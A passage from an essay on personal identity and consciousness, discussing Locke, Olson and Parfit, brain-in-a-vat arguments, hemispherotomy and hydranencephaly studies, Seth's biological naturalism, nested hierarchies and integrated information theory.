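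Williford also denies that Schlicht can solve the problem of counting episodes by appealing to the organism. An organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, and it is as hard to say exactly what makes it one thing as to say where one experience ends and the next begins. We do tell experiences apart by whose they are, but this may only be convenient. Williford remarks that we could talk about the acorns' squirrel instead of the squirrel's acorns, but we find squirrels more interesting. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks there is an exact principle for counting organisms. For ordinary purposes, though, organisms are still much easier to count than experiences. A vet can count the dogs in her waiting room without knowing how many experiences they are having.

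Williford also denies that consciousness is a thing. He says it is a process, more like a wave than like the water it passes through, and that strictly no subject exists as a thing in its own right. Each episode has the same form of self-awareness as the one before, and when we look back over them we imagine a single lasting subject. So someone can reject the reification of consciousness as firmly as Bennett and Hacker do and still deny that the whole organism is the subject to which our experiences seem to appear.

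### The prince and the cobbler

If a patient's consciousness could continue in a vat while doctors kept the rest of the body alive, we would have to ask which of the two was the patient. Locke described a simpler case in 1694, in the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The soul of a prince, taking with it the consciousness of his past life, enters the body of a cobbler whose own soul has left. Locke thought everyone would see that the person in the cobbler's body was now the prince, and responsible for what the prince had done. But he would not be the same man as the prince.

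Locke could say this because he meant different things by "man" and "person". A man is a living animal of a certain shape, and like an oak or a horse he continues as long as his life does, even as the matter in his body changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places, and it extends as far into the past as its consciousness of past actions does. Locke even said that if your little finger were cut off and your consciousness went with it, the little finger would be the person.

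On Locke's theory, being the same person consists in a relation between experiences. In his story, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body and takes the prince's consciousness with it. The resulting man is the same person as the prince because he is conscious of the prince's deeds as his own, and this could be so even if nothing had moved from one body to the other. The story makes it easy to imagine consciousness as a thing that moves about, but the theory doesn't require any such thing.

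Locke called "person" a forensic term, one that belongs to questions of responsibility, praise and punishment. Bennett and Hacker take up this idea, describing persons as human beings who use language, know good from evil and have rights and duties. On their view, "person" describes an animal's abilities and its standing towards others. Dennett discusses the related idea that whether something counts as a person depends partly on whether others treat it as one. If "person" is a word of this kind, a person is no more an extra item inside a human being than a citizen is. Locke, however, thought that a person could move from one human body to another, which a citizen cannot do.

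### The thinking animal

Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, gave the best-known argument against Locke's followers. It needs no thought experiment, only somebody in a chair:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the only thing in your chair that is thinking.
4. So you are that animal.

Anyone who thinks that you are not an animal has to reject one of three premises: that there is a human animal in your chair, that it thinks, and that you are the only thinker there. The first is hard to reject unless you also doubt that there are dogs. The second is hard to reject because the animal has a healthy human brain and had the same schooling as you. Rejecting the third means accepting that two thinkers are in the chair with exactly the same thoughts. When you think "I am a person and not an animal", the animal thinks so too,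 and it is wrong. You would then need some way of telling that you are not the one making the mistake, but any reason you found would also occur to the animal.

The argument does not depend on whether thinking is a process, a state or an activity, so it is independent of the reification objection. But the two fit well together. If thinking is something an animal does, we should expect to find one thinker in the chair, as we would find one walker if the animal got up and walked.

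Olson's conclusion is hard to accept in the case of brain transplants. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another person's empty skull, and the patient wakes up with your memories and character. Locke would say the patient is you. Olson has to say you are still on the first operating table, alive and breathing but without a mind, and that the surgeons have only moved one of your organs to somebody else, as they might a liver. He thinks we resist this because we care so much about memories and character that we mistake their continuing for our own survival.

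### Parfit's thinking part

In *We Are Not Human Beings* (2012), the British philosopher Derek Parfit offered Locke's followers a reply to the argument about the chair. He proposed that you are the conscious, thinking, controlling part of the human animal. The animal thinks only because it has a part that thinks, much as a man is tattooed because his arm is. So only one thing in the chair thinks in its own right, and you are that thing. If surgeons transplanted this part, you would go with it, as most people expect.

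Bennett and Hacker would say this commits the part-whole fallacy, and would object that if Parfit were only the thinking part of an animal, he would weigh three pounds. Parfit can answer that we use "I" in two ways, sometimes for the thinking part and sometimes for the whole animal. Similarly, a driver who says "I'm parked round the corner" is talking about his car, and nobody supposes that he thinks he is a car. The part-whole objection is also weaker against Parfit than against a careless neuroscientist, because Parfit openly proposes an account of what thinks and does not rely on the ordinary use of "think" to prove it.

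Parfit could also turn Olson's argument against him. If surgeons removed someone's head and kept it alive, and it went on talking sensibly, the head could apparently think, and it is hard to see why it could not have done so while it was attached. Olson would then also have two thinkers in the chair, the animal and its head, and would have to explain how you know that you are not the head. He takes the problem seriously, and one drastic reply that attracts him is that there may be no heads or brains, only small particles arranged in the way we call a head. A defender of the animal who gave this reply would be accusing his opponents of reifying the brain.

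A more modest worry about Parfit's view is that it turns a function, conscious thinking, into a part. Naming a part by its function is usually harmless. The heart is the part that pumps blood, and a surgeon can hold it in her hand. But "the busy part of town" may be the market square in the morning and the streets round the station at six o'clock, so the phrase doesn't name one fixed place. Parfit needs "the part that thinks" to pick out a particular part, as "the part that pumps blood" does.

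If the conscious part that Parfit says we are is the cerebrum, it is a thing, but it does a great deal that nobody experiences, such as recognising marks on paper as words. Identifying a person with her cerebrum therefore brings her no closer to being her consciousness than identifying her with the whole animal. A cerebrum can also be kept in a jar after its owner's death, and Parfit would not have wanted to say that the person was in the jar. If the part is instead only the tissue producing conscious thought at the moment, it changes when she stops listening to the radio and begins to add up a bill, and there may be no such part while she sleeps without dreaming. In that case "the conscious part", like "the busy part of town", refers to wherever an activity is happening, and Parfit has mistaken the activity for a thing.

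Parfit could reply that the part is the cerebrum for as long as it can support consciousness. She would then exist through dreamless sleep but not as a dead cerebrum in a jar. But this doesn't explain why a capacity for consciousness should belong to the cerebrum alone, when the cerebrum cannot wake up without the brainstem or survive for long without blood. Olson doubts that anyone can draw a principled line round the parts directly involved in thinking. Walking raises the same problem, since it needs legs but also a back, a sense of balance and a heart. Parfit could say that most things have vague edges, and that nobody doubts that mountains exist even though they have no exact foot. That would answer doubts about a few cells at the boundary, but it wouldn't explain why we should prefer the cerebrum to the whole brain or the whole animal. His best reason for preferring it is that we believe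 we would go where our cerebrum went, and Olson has already offered another explanation of that belief.

Parfit could fall back on a position that doesn't involve a thinking part. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he had argued that a person is not a separate entity in addition to a brain, a body and a series of connected experiences, just as a nation is nothing in addition to its citizens, their territory and what they do together. He also argued that when we care about surviving, we have reason to care that our memories, intentions and character continue, and that being the same person or the same animal matters much less. On that view, even if Olson persuaded the prince that he was an animal and would soon be lying mindless in the palace, the prince would still have good reason to care what happened to the person in the cobbler's shop who had his memories, intentions and character.

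## Does consciousness need a whole living body?

If Williford is right that a brain in a vat would be conscious, that counts against the organism view. But the claim that consciousness depends on the body can mean either that a brain cannot be conscious without the rest of its body or that an agent cannot be conscious unless it is alive. One of these could be true and the other false, since a brain in a vat would be living tissue without a body, and a walking robot would have a body without being alive.

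### Cutting the connections

Someone who breaks her neck may be unable to feel or move anything below it, but she can be awake and describe what has happened to her. Her brain is still partly connected to her body. The vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut, does not run through the spinal cord, and hormones still reach her brain in the blood.

*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini 2020) describes more drastic cases. Damage to the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, can cause locked-in syndrome, in which a patient can only blink and move her eyes up and down. She can answer questions with these movements, so nobody doubts that she is conscious. Some patients cannot make even these movements, and it would be strange to think that a patient's experience stops when she can no longer blink.

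Locked-in patients can still see and hear. In the worst cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, patients cannot move at all and also lose many sensory signals. They may lack the reflexes that doctors use to rule out brain death, although their brains' electrical activity looks normal or only slightly slow. Many have vivid dreams and hallucinations. Most who recover are confused about the period of their illness, but some remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed.

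These patients are a problem for anyone who thinks that having an experience always involves moving or sensing at the time. Schlicht argued that seeing, grasping and feeling an emotion involve the body, but a paralysed woman can hallucinate a face without moving. Noë could say that she is drawing on skills she learned when she could move, but those skills would then be in her brain, where his opponents say experience is.

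But these patients' brains all still depend on their living bodies for oxygen, sugar and hormones. So these cases, like dreams, don't show whether experience could continue without a body.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues use the term "island of awareness" for a stream of consciousness that is not shaped by sensory signals and cannot be expressed through movement. Dreaming does not qualify, because an alarm clock can wake the dreamer. Bayne and colleagues thought one place to look for an island was in children who have had a hemispherotomy.

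Surgeons perform hemispherotomies on children with severe epilepsy that drugs do not control. They cut the connections between the diseased half of the brain and everything else, including the other half, the brainstem and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They leave the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. Seizures can no longer spread from it, and the child talks and plays using the other half. But nobody can find out whether the disconnected half feels anything by asking it, because it cannot receive a question or give an answer.

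In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) examined the electrical activity of this tissue in ten children, who were between two and eleven years old when first recorded. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child was recorded while awake with 19 scalp electrodes, once in the year before the operation and once between seven months and three years after it.

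Such recordings contain a mixture of slow and fast waves. Slow waves are stronger in everybody, but the difference is much greater in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Colombo and colleagues measured it by fitting a straight line:

> log P(f) ≈ a + b log f

Here P(f) is the power of the waves at frequency f, and b, the spectral exponent, is the slope of the line. The stronger the slow waves are relative to the fast ones, the more negative b is. Earlier researchers had found that b is a good guide to whether people are conscious, even when they cannot respond, as in locked-in syndrome or when dreaming under the anaesthetic ketamine.

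After the operation, b became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, while the other side showed no reliable change. Colombo and colleagues compared these results with recordings of 44 healthy children, awake and napping. The connected side resembled an awake brain, while at the same moment the disconnected side resembled a brain between moderately deep and very deep sleep. The disconnected side still differed from ordinary sleep, with weaker, slower waves and no spindles, the short bursts of activity that the thalamus produces in sleeping people.

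Colombo and colleagues reasonably conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. The comparison with sleep shows why they are cautious. In one large survey, people in the deepest stage of sleep had some conscious experience about 30% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, are conscious despite having strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small patch of wakeful activity.

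Earlier studies, which used brain scans that track blood flow, had made an island of awareness seem more likely. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children and found that the disconnected hemisphere had kept its usual networks, sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together. Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* reports similar results from 26 people, some of them up to 19 years after the operation. But the same networks persist in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of experience.

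Bayne and colleagues discuss a more direct test, in which an experimenter stimulates the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measures how complex the response is. The response is complex in people who later report that they were dreaming or having experiences under ketamine. However, the pulse could be dangerous in a hemisphere prone to seizures.

Even if the disconnected cortex is unconscious, that doesn't show that a brain needs a body to be conscious, because the tissue had lost its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, which are parts of the brain, as well as to the body. The healthy side lost its links to the disconnected tissue but stayed awake, so Colombo and colleagues think the slow waves come mainly from the loss of signals from these deeper structures. Testing whether a brain can be conscious without a body would require isolating a whole brain.

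The closest anyone has come to testing whether consciousness needs a whole living body is an experiment on dead pigs. Vrselja and colleagues removed the animals' brains up to four hours after death and supplied them with oxygen and nutrients. Many of the cells worked again for several hours, and there was some activity at the connections between nerve cells, but no organised activity across the whole brain. Bayne and colleagues point out that the fluid contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so we don't know what would have happened without it. Finding an island of awareness in such a brain, meaning consciousness cut off from the body and the outside world, would count against views like Noë's, on which experience involves the body and its surroundings. Other theories allow for islands but differ on where to expect them. On integrated information theory, for example, whether a piece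 of tissue is conscious depends on how strongly its parts affect one another.

### Building the vat

Suppose that scientists repeated the pig experiment without the drug and tried to keep the brain conscious. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, work out what their equipment would have to do:

1. It would have to keep the brain alive. When a region of the brain becomes more active, the blood vessels there let in more blood, so a pump running at a constant rate is not enough. The equipment would have to direct the flow to where the brain needs it, and keep replacing oxygen, glucose and salts as the cells use them up.
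2. It would have to take its orders from the brain. A brain is active even when nothing stimulates it, and this activity affects what it will need next. So the scientists could not simply set the controls from outside. The brain would have to regulate the equipment, as it now helps to regulate the heart and glands, while the equipment regulated the brain.
3. It would have to replace the senses. The signals from our eyes change whenever we move them, so a device attached to the optic nerve would have to keep in step with every movement that the brain ordered. Thompson and Cosmelli think that probably the only way to do this is to give the brain artificial sense organs and limbs that it can control.

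They conclude that a vat that did all this would be a body. By "body" they mean a system that sustains itself and controls its own contact with the world, whatever it is made of. The scientists would have built a new embodied agent rather than a brain in a vat.

The argument is strong if the aim is to give the brain the same experiences as yours. But the paralysed patients show that people can be conscious without much of what the third step supplies, and Thompson and Cosmelli admit that some kind of consciousness might be possible with less. The first two steps are harder to avoid. Everybody agrees that a brain must be kept alive to be conscious, but they dispute whether what keeps it alive only causes the experience or is part of what the experience consists of.

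### Cause or part?

Block thinks the body is only a cause of experience, not part of it. Bayne and colleagues explain this kind of cause with the example of lightning starting a forest fire. A cigarette could have started the fire instead, and neither is part of it. On Block's view, a brain in the right state would have the experience even if it had formed by chance from stray particles and had never had a body.

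Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such a brain would be like a stomach without a body, which might go through the same sequence of states as yours without digesting anything. The comparison doesn't settle whether they are right, because it depends on whether digestion means breaking food down or feeding an animal. In the early nineteenth century the American army surgeon William Beaumont drew gastric juice from a patient through an old gunshot wound and found that it dissolved beef in a bottle. This was digestion in the first sense but not the second. Block thinks that experience is like breaking food down, which can happen in a bottle, and Thompson and Cosmelli think that it is more like feeding an animal.

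We might try to settle whether the body is part of consciousness or merely a cause of it by asking whether something else could do the body's job. A lit cigarette and lightning can both start a fire, though they have little in common except heat, so it is natural to call each of them merely a cause of the fire. But if Thompson and Cosmelli are right, anything that replaced the body would have to do most of what a body does. Replacing the body would then not show that it is merely a cause, just as replacing a car's engine does not show that the engine isn't part of the car.

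However, a brain and a body can regulate each other closely without both being parts of the experience. A diver's breathing valve gives her air whenever she inhales, and she depends on it throughout the dive, but it is not part of her seeing a fish.

Thompson and Cosmelli have a better argument, based on the distinction between state consciousness and creature consciousness. The philosopher Jesse Prinz had pointed out that nobody has found any cells outside the brain whose activity matches the contents of experience. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that the experiments he has in mind compare different experiences in people who are already awake. Such experiments may explain why a woman sees a face rather than a house, but not why she is conscious at all. Being conscious at all depends on structures deep in the brain that also regulate the body and have many connections with its glands and immune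 system. So an explanation of why she is conscious may have to mention more than her brain.

This is a good reason for scientists not to assume that the explanation of consciousness lies entirely in the brain, but it does not show that part of the explanation lies outside it. One fuse box can serve both the lights and the lift, and the lights will still work if somebody removes the lift. Similarly, the structures that regulate the heart may also keep the cortex awake, and the heart may contribute to wakefulness only by supplying blood.

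### Must a conscious agent be alive?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness is tied to life by more than the brain's need for blood. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. (Searle coined the name for a somewhat different view.) A biological naturalist doesn't have to say that a brain needs the rest of its body to be conscious, since a brain in a vat would be alive.

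Seth's main opponents are computational functionalists, who think the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. They often appeal to a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a woman's brain cells one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. She would behave as she always had, and it is hard to believe that her experience would fade while she went on describing it.

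Seth doubts that any such device is possible, because a brain cell's signals are bound up with its staying alive. Some cells may fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of harmful molecules. Cells also communicate by nitric oxide, which drifts through their membranes, so a silicon device would have to detect it in an impossibly large number of places. If the devices couldn't do exactly what the cells did, the woman would behave differently, and the argument would fail. These facts show that an exact copy would be very hard to make, but a functionalist can answer that consciousness may not require one, since people can all have headaches even though no two brains are exactly alike.

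Seth also argues for his own view, roughly as follows:

1. What we perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals it receives.
2. The brain also makes guesses about the state of the body, and it uses these mainly to control the body, not to find out about it. For example, our blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, which keeps us from fainting. Emotions and moods belong to this kind of control, which is why they feel good or bad.
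3. The body's effort to keep itself going is not confined to the brain. Every cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and the membrane around them, which biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory makes cars, but a cell makes itself.
4. The process by which cells maintain themselves and the process by which brains make guesses may be the same process, since we can describe both as minimising a quantity called free energy.
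5. So experience depends on being a living thing that maintains itself.

The second step is a plausible account of hunger, nausea or dread, but a less plausible account of seeing a grey lamp post. The fourth is the boldest, and Seth acknowledges that scientists still disagree about what it means. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological naturalism but thinks it is probably a mistake to base so much of it on prediction.

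The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes several other replies to Seth. Leonard Dung observes that Seth needs to show both that only living things have some feature and that consciousness requires that feature. Matthias Michel says that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that our living bodies do much unconsciously, such as digesting food and fighting infections.

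Seth could answer that he says only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is enough, so living things that aren't conscious don't refute him. But he still needs a reason to think that life is necessary. Although every conscious being we know of is alive, they are all also made largely of carbon compounds, and Seth doesn't think carbon is necessary. So he can't rely on the fact that they are all alive, and the rest of his argument does not yet show why life should matter when carbon doesn't.

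Seth also makes a more modest claim, that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things. He says this is the easiest claim to defend, and it seems right, at least for human beings. Hunger, for example, can make other people seem more annoying, which is hard to explain if the self is a pure observer attached to a body.

### Functions and relations

Seth thinks that a computer simulating a brain need not be conscious, just as "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." A functionalist will agree that simulated rain wets nothing but point out that a computer simulating addition really does add. Whether the simulated brain would be conscious depends on whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition, and neither side can assume the answer.

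Functionalists can also accept much of what Seth says about life. Maintaining itself is something an organism does, so a functionalist who is persuaded that this matters can add it to the functions that consciousness requires. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If somebody built a machine that repaired itself and regulated its own energy supply, Seth might call it alive in the relevant sense, and the functionalist might say it had the relevant functions. They would then disagree more about how to describe the machine than about what could be conscious.

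Mitchell and Jennings (2025), in *Consciousness needs a subject*, propose that to be conscious is to be a subject, and that neither computations nor biological materials are what matter. A subject, they say, is something with certain relations between itself and the world, between its own parts, and between its past and its future. According to Closer To Truth's *Mitchell and Jennings's Consciousness Needs a Subject*, a summary that Mitchell checked, they think that when you see red, you experience being yourself seeing red. A subject has interests, and its memories, habits and plans make it the particular subject it is. They think such subjects came before consciousness, both in evolution and in the order of explanation.

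This agrees with the reification objection, since it makes consciousness something that belongs to a subject and could not exist by itself. But the subject doesn't have to be an organism. Mitchell and Jennings say the relations could well exist in artificial systems. Seth thinks ordinary digital computers are unlikely to be conscious, and that consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

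Stated so generally, the relations seem insufficient for consciousness, and not all of them seem necessary. Ryle's University deals with the world around it, its departments report to one another, and it has archives, habits and plans. It also keeps itself going, but nobody thinks it feels anything. Mitchell and Jennings can reply that they mean relations between levels of information processing inside a subject, not between departments, but then they have to explain the difference without appealing to consciousness or life.

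A newborn baby poses the opposite problem because it can be in pain but has hardly any memories and no plans. They might say that a baby's interests are enough to make it a subject, because it needs food and warmth even without plans. That is a good answer, but these are the interests of a living body, and Seth would say that this supports his view.

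## How do an organism's levels of functioning fit together?

A newborn baby digests milk and feels hungry, and in a few years she will also be able to do arithmetic. We naturally call digestion a lower level of functioning and arithmetic a higher one. People who think that they are their consciousness put themselves at the top, and regard everything below as machinery that serves them or gets in their way. Whether they are right depends on what makes one level higher than another.

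### Armies and livers

Biologists distinguish between nested and non-nested hierarchies. A liver and its cells form a nested hierarchy because the liver is made of its cells. It can't exist apart from them, and no cell is in command. An army is a non-nested hierarchy because a general gives his soldiers orders but is physically separate from them. *Mind as a nested operational architectonics of the brain* (Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts, 2012) describes the higher levels of a non-nested hierarchy as physically independent of the lower ones and in tight control of them, while a nested hierarchy has no central control.

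The American neurologist Todd Feinberg thinks this difference helps explain why a mind seems to be one thing. His paper *The nested hierarchy of consciousness* (2000) starts from what philosophers call the grain problem. A brain consists of billions of separate cells doing different jobs, but a clear sky looks smooth, and the person looking at it seems to be a single subject.

When a man sees his grandmother's face, some cells in his visual cortex respond to short lines, others to shapes, and others to faces. Feinberg argues that the man sees the lines and colours as parts of the face, and that they belong to what he sees as cells belong to a liver. On this view, no cell or small group of cells at the top has to see the face for him, as one would if the brain were organised only like an army. If this is right, a person who places herself at the top is mistaking an arrangement like a liver's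 for one like an army's.

In *The nested neural hierarchy and the self* (2011), Feinberg divides the nervous system into one system that deals with the inside of the body, one that deals with the outside world, and one that integrates the two. He also says that the brain has both nested and non-nested features, and that nothing else in nature is quite like it. The brain's regions are connected, but they are not inside one another, as the cortex is not made of brainstem. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts therefore propose that the brain's activity is nested. In their theory, brief operations by small groups of cells, such as registering a colour or a shape, synchronise to form a larger operation, much as notes combine into a chord.

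This fits the view that consciousness is an activity, but it doesn't settle which unconscious processes belong to that activity. The process that picked out the lines in the grandmother's face may be part of seeing her, or it may be an earlier step that prepared for it. Feinberg's theory requires it to be part of the seeing. We can't tell whether it is from how the face looks to the man, because he doesn't experience the process.

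### A triangle in a quadrilateral

Aristotle gave an older account of levels in *On the Soul*. Plants feed, grow and reproduce. Animals also perceive, and human beings also reason. He said that the power of nutrition is in the power of perception as a triangle is in a quadrilateral.

Aristotle added that the triangle is there only potentially. A square has no triangle in it until somebody draws a diagonal, whereas a liver contains actual cells, which a biologist can take out and keep alive in a dish. So Aristotle makes a stronger claim with his comparison than Feinberg does with his. A dog even feeds itself as an animal does, by smelling its food and going after it, so it is not a plant with eyes and a nose attached.

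The philosopher Matthew Boyle asks whether reason is related to the rest of the human mind in the same way. In *Additive Theories of Rationality* (2012), he criticises philosophers who first explain perception and desire without mentioning reason, and then add reason as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. On such a theory, a woman smells smoke just as a dog would, and then uses her reason to inspect what she has smelled and decide whether to believe that there is a fire. Candace Vogler, in *The Intellectual Animal*, describes this as treating human beings as "primates with thinking caps".

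Boyle thinks that additive theories inherit two problems from Descartes:

- Descartes could not explain how an immaterial mind moves a body. An additive theorist has to explain how perceptions that have nothing to do with reasons can give the woman a reason to believe something, and don't merely push her into believing it.
- Descartes also had trouble explaining why a person's body is more to her than a vehicle. If the woman is a reasoner who oversees an animal's perceptions and desires, Boyle asks what entitles her to call that animal "I" and not "it".

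The problem about "I" also applies to anyone who identifies herself with her consciousness. On this view, her hunger and sense of smell are outside her, so she has to explain what makes them hers. Monitoring them isn't enough, because a nurse can monitor a patient's breathing without it becoming the nurse's own.

Boyle proposes instead that reason transforms the other powers. When a woman smells smoke, she already takes it as a sign of fire, and she could tell you why she thinks so. Boyle traces this view to Aristotle. *Human Rationality* (2021) questions his reading of Aristotle and Descartes, though his two problems would remain even if he had the history wrong.

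*Transformative Theories of Rationality* raises a good objection to the idea that reason changes perception itself. It argues that if other animals do not perceive in exactly the sense in which we do, they do not perceive at all, and some of them plainly do. Aristotle's geometry suggests an answer. A triangle and a square are both figures in the full sense, although a square is not a triangle with something added. Perhaps a dog's seeing and a woman's seeing are likewise both seeing in the full sense, although hers is not a dog's seeing with something added.

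But some human perception seems to be unaffected by reason. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one ends in arrowheads that point outwards and the other in arrowheads that point inwards, and they still look unequal after you have measured them. So reason probably changes what people do with their perceptions more than it changes how things look. Boyle's point about "I" still holds, since the person who sees the lines as unequal is the same person who measures them.

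### Children without a cortex

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has proposed a scientific counterpart to Aristotle's levels. *The nested hierarchy of self and its trauma* (Scalabrini, Mucci and Northoff, 2022) summarises the lowest level as a "proto self", which is largely unconscious and produces primitive feelings of the body. It describes the "core self" as a person's momentary relation to her surroundings, and the "autobiographical self" as dependent on memory. When a cook burns her hand on a hot pan, feeling the pan belongs to her core self, and remembering that she did the same thing last Christmas belongs to her autobiographical self.

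If the levels are like this, the lower ones should be able to exist without the higher ones. Striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who lose most of the cerebral cortex before birth, often through a stroke in the womb. Fluid fills the space, but the brainstem is usually intact. Doctors have routinely classed these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that consciousness does not require a cortex. He thinks that the upper brainstem supports basic consciousness by bringing together what is happening around an animal, what it needs and what it could do next, and that the cortex makes the contents of consciousness richer. He cites operations in which the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, working with the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper, removed large pieces of cortex from epileptic patients under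 local anaesthetic while talking with them, and the patients never lost consciousness.

Merker also read more than 26,000 messages between the families of children with hydranencephaly and spent a week with five of the children, who were between ten months and five years old. They smiled, laughed and cried, and they preferred some people, toys and tunes to others. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise. They also had absence seizures, in which a person stares blankly and stops responding for a few seconds. Merker considers these seizures weighty evidence that the children are conscious, since they are lapses of consciousness, which only a child who is otherwise conscious can have.

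Merker responds to the objection that the children's behaviour depends on the scraps of cortex that usually survive. He notes that these are often in the visual areas and hardly ever in the auditory ones, but the children generally hear better than they see, so their behaviour doesn't match the surviving cortex.

Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, later surveyed 108 people who cared for such children. Of those who answered each question, 96% said that the child felt pain, 93% that the child could hear and 81% that the child was aware of his or her surroundings. Only 24% said that the child showed awareness of his or her own body, and 9% had seen the child touch or turn to a part that hurt. Many of the children could hardly move, which may explain the last figure. The caregivers were volunteers from a support group and may have been unusually hopeful, but if their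 answers had reflected only wishful thinking, the two low figures would probably have been higher.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, object that Merker relied on his impressions of five children without analysing images of their brains or measuring their responses, and that unconscious animals can show many such responses as reflexes. They add that animals that lose the visual part of the midbrain can still see fairly well, while people who lose the primary visual cortex go blind. This is a strong point against the idea that the midbrain produces human visual experience, but a weaker one against Merker's claim that the brainstem supports some kind of consciousness, since he allows that the cortex supplies most of what adults experience.

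In *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, Coenen (2007) accepts that the midbrain is crucial for being awake but distinguishes wakefulness from phenomenal consciousness. By contrast, *Methodological issues in consciousness research* reports the philosopher Smith's argument that the children have phenomenal consciousness but lack access consciousness in the normal sense. Nobody has a test that would decide between these views, because the children cannot describe what they feel.

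Blindsight makes Merker's view harder to defend. DB's midbrain worked well enough for him to point at lights, yet he said he saw nothing. Aleman and Merker suggest that a brainstem may be able to sustain consciousness by itself, particularly when it matures without ever receiving signals from a cortex. That would explain the difference between DB and the children, but it would also make the children a poor guide to what the brainstem does in everybody else. The children's behaviour is still a good reason to give them painkillers, because being wrong about their pain could do so much harm.

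### Three levels in the scanner

Qin, Wang and Northoff looked for nested levels in healthy adults. *Linking bodily, environmental and mental states in the self* (2020) pools earlier brain-scanning studies by a method called activation likelihood estimation, which takes the places where each study found a peak of activity and works out where the peaks cluster more than they would by chance. They sorted the studies into three levels:

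| Level | What people did in the scanner | Where the peaks clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Interoceptive (the inside of the body) | Attended to sensations such as their heartbeat, breathing or gut | The insula, a fold of cortex deep in each side of the brain, among other places |
| Exteroceptive (the body from outside) | Responded to their own face or to signals about their body's position | The insula, the front of the medial prefrontal cortex, and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes |
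| Mental | Judged, for example, whether an adjective described them | All three of these regions, with the cingulate cortex and more of the medial prefrontal cortex |

The insula was involved at every level, and each level seems to add regions to the one below. Northoff and his colleagues describe this as a nested hierarchy, and Scalabrini and colleagues compare its layers to Russian dolls. The regions don't nest perfectly, since in their summary the thalamus is listed for the interoceptive and mental levels but not for the exteroceptive one.

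A more serious difficulty is that activities can share brain regions without being nested. A family may cook breakfast and dinner in the same kitchen, but dinner doesn't contain breakfast. The insula is active in many scanning experiments that have nothing to do with the self, so it may simply help people notice whatever matters at the moment.

People can also lose the insula and keep a self. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reproduces an interview, reported by Damasio, with a patient who had lost it on both sides to an infection. Asked what he would say if told that he wasn't there, he answered, "I'd say you've gone blind and deaf." Scientific American describes tests on a man called Roger, who had damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex. While moving a blue box around a computer screen, he could easily tell when the program was interfering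 with his control. If the insula were the innermost level, losing it should have done more harm than this.

### The nesting problem

If the levels do nest, we have to ask which of them are conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has pressed this question against almost every theory of consciousness. Whatever feature is thought to make a system conscious, such as sharing information widely or keeping track of its own states, a whole animal probably has it, but some of the animal's parts and some of the groups it belongs to may have it too. The gut, for example, has about half a billion nerve cells. A nation takes in information, processes it, represents itself and acts, and Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States is conscious by the standards of most materialist theories.

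Some features of an organism also belong to its parts, and others don't. A dog and its cells are both alive, and nothing odd follows from this, but a dog's liver doesn't walk when the dog does. If consciousness is like walking, we can say that only the dog is conscious, as Bennett and Hacker would. But if it is like being alive, there may be many streams of experience in one dog, and the organism view would be only part of the truth.

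Defenders of that view can't solve the problem just by adding life to their criterion, because cells are alive too. They would do better to require something that only the whole animal does, such as finding food and avoiding danger. That requirement rules out the liver but perhaps not a colony of bees.

Owen (2024), in *The neglected conscious subject in consciousness science*, offers a different solution. He argues that experiences always have a bearer, and that we can explain why they are unified if the bearer has no separable parts. He identifies it with a person's "substantial form", which for followers of Aquinas is what makes a body a single living human being. Something without separable parts contains no smaller subjects, so the problem doesn't arise. But a form in this sense was meant to be the way a living thing's matter is organised, and Owen treats it as the bearer of experiences.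 Someone who accepts the reification objection will say that he has turned an organisation into an entity.

### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has given the most exact answer to the nesting problem. His integrated information theory, first proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is measured by Φ (phi). The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* explains integrated information roughly as the information a whole system has beyond the information in its parts.

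To find Φ, you imagine cutting the system in two where the cut least changes how its parts affect one another, and you measure that change. Two lamps with separate switches have a Φ of zero because cutting between them changes nothing. If each lamp's state depends on whether the other was on a moment ago, the cut changes something, so Φ is above zero.

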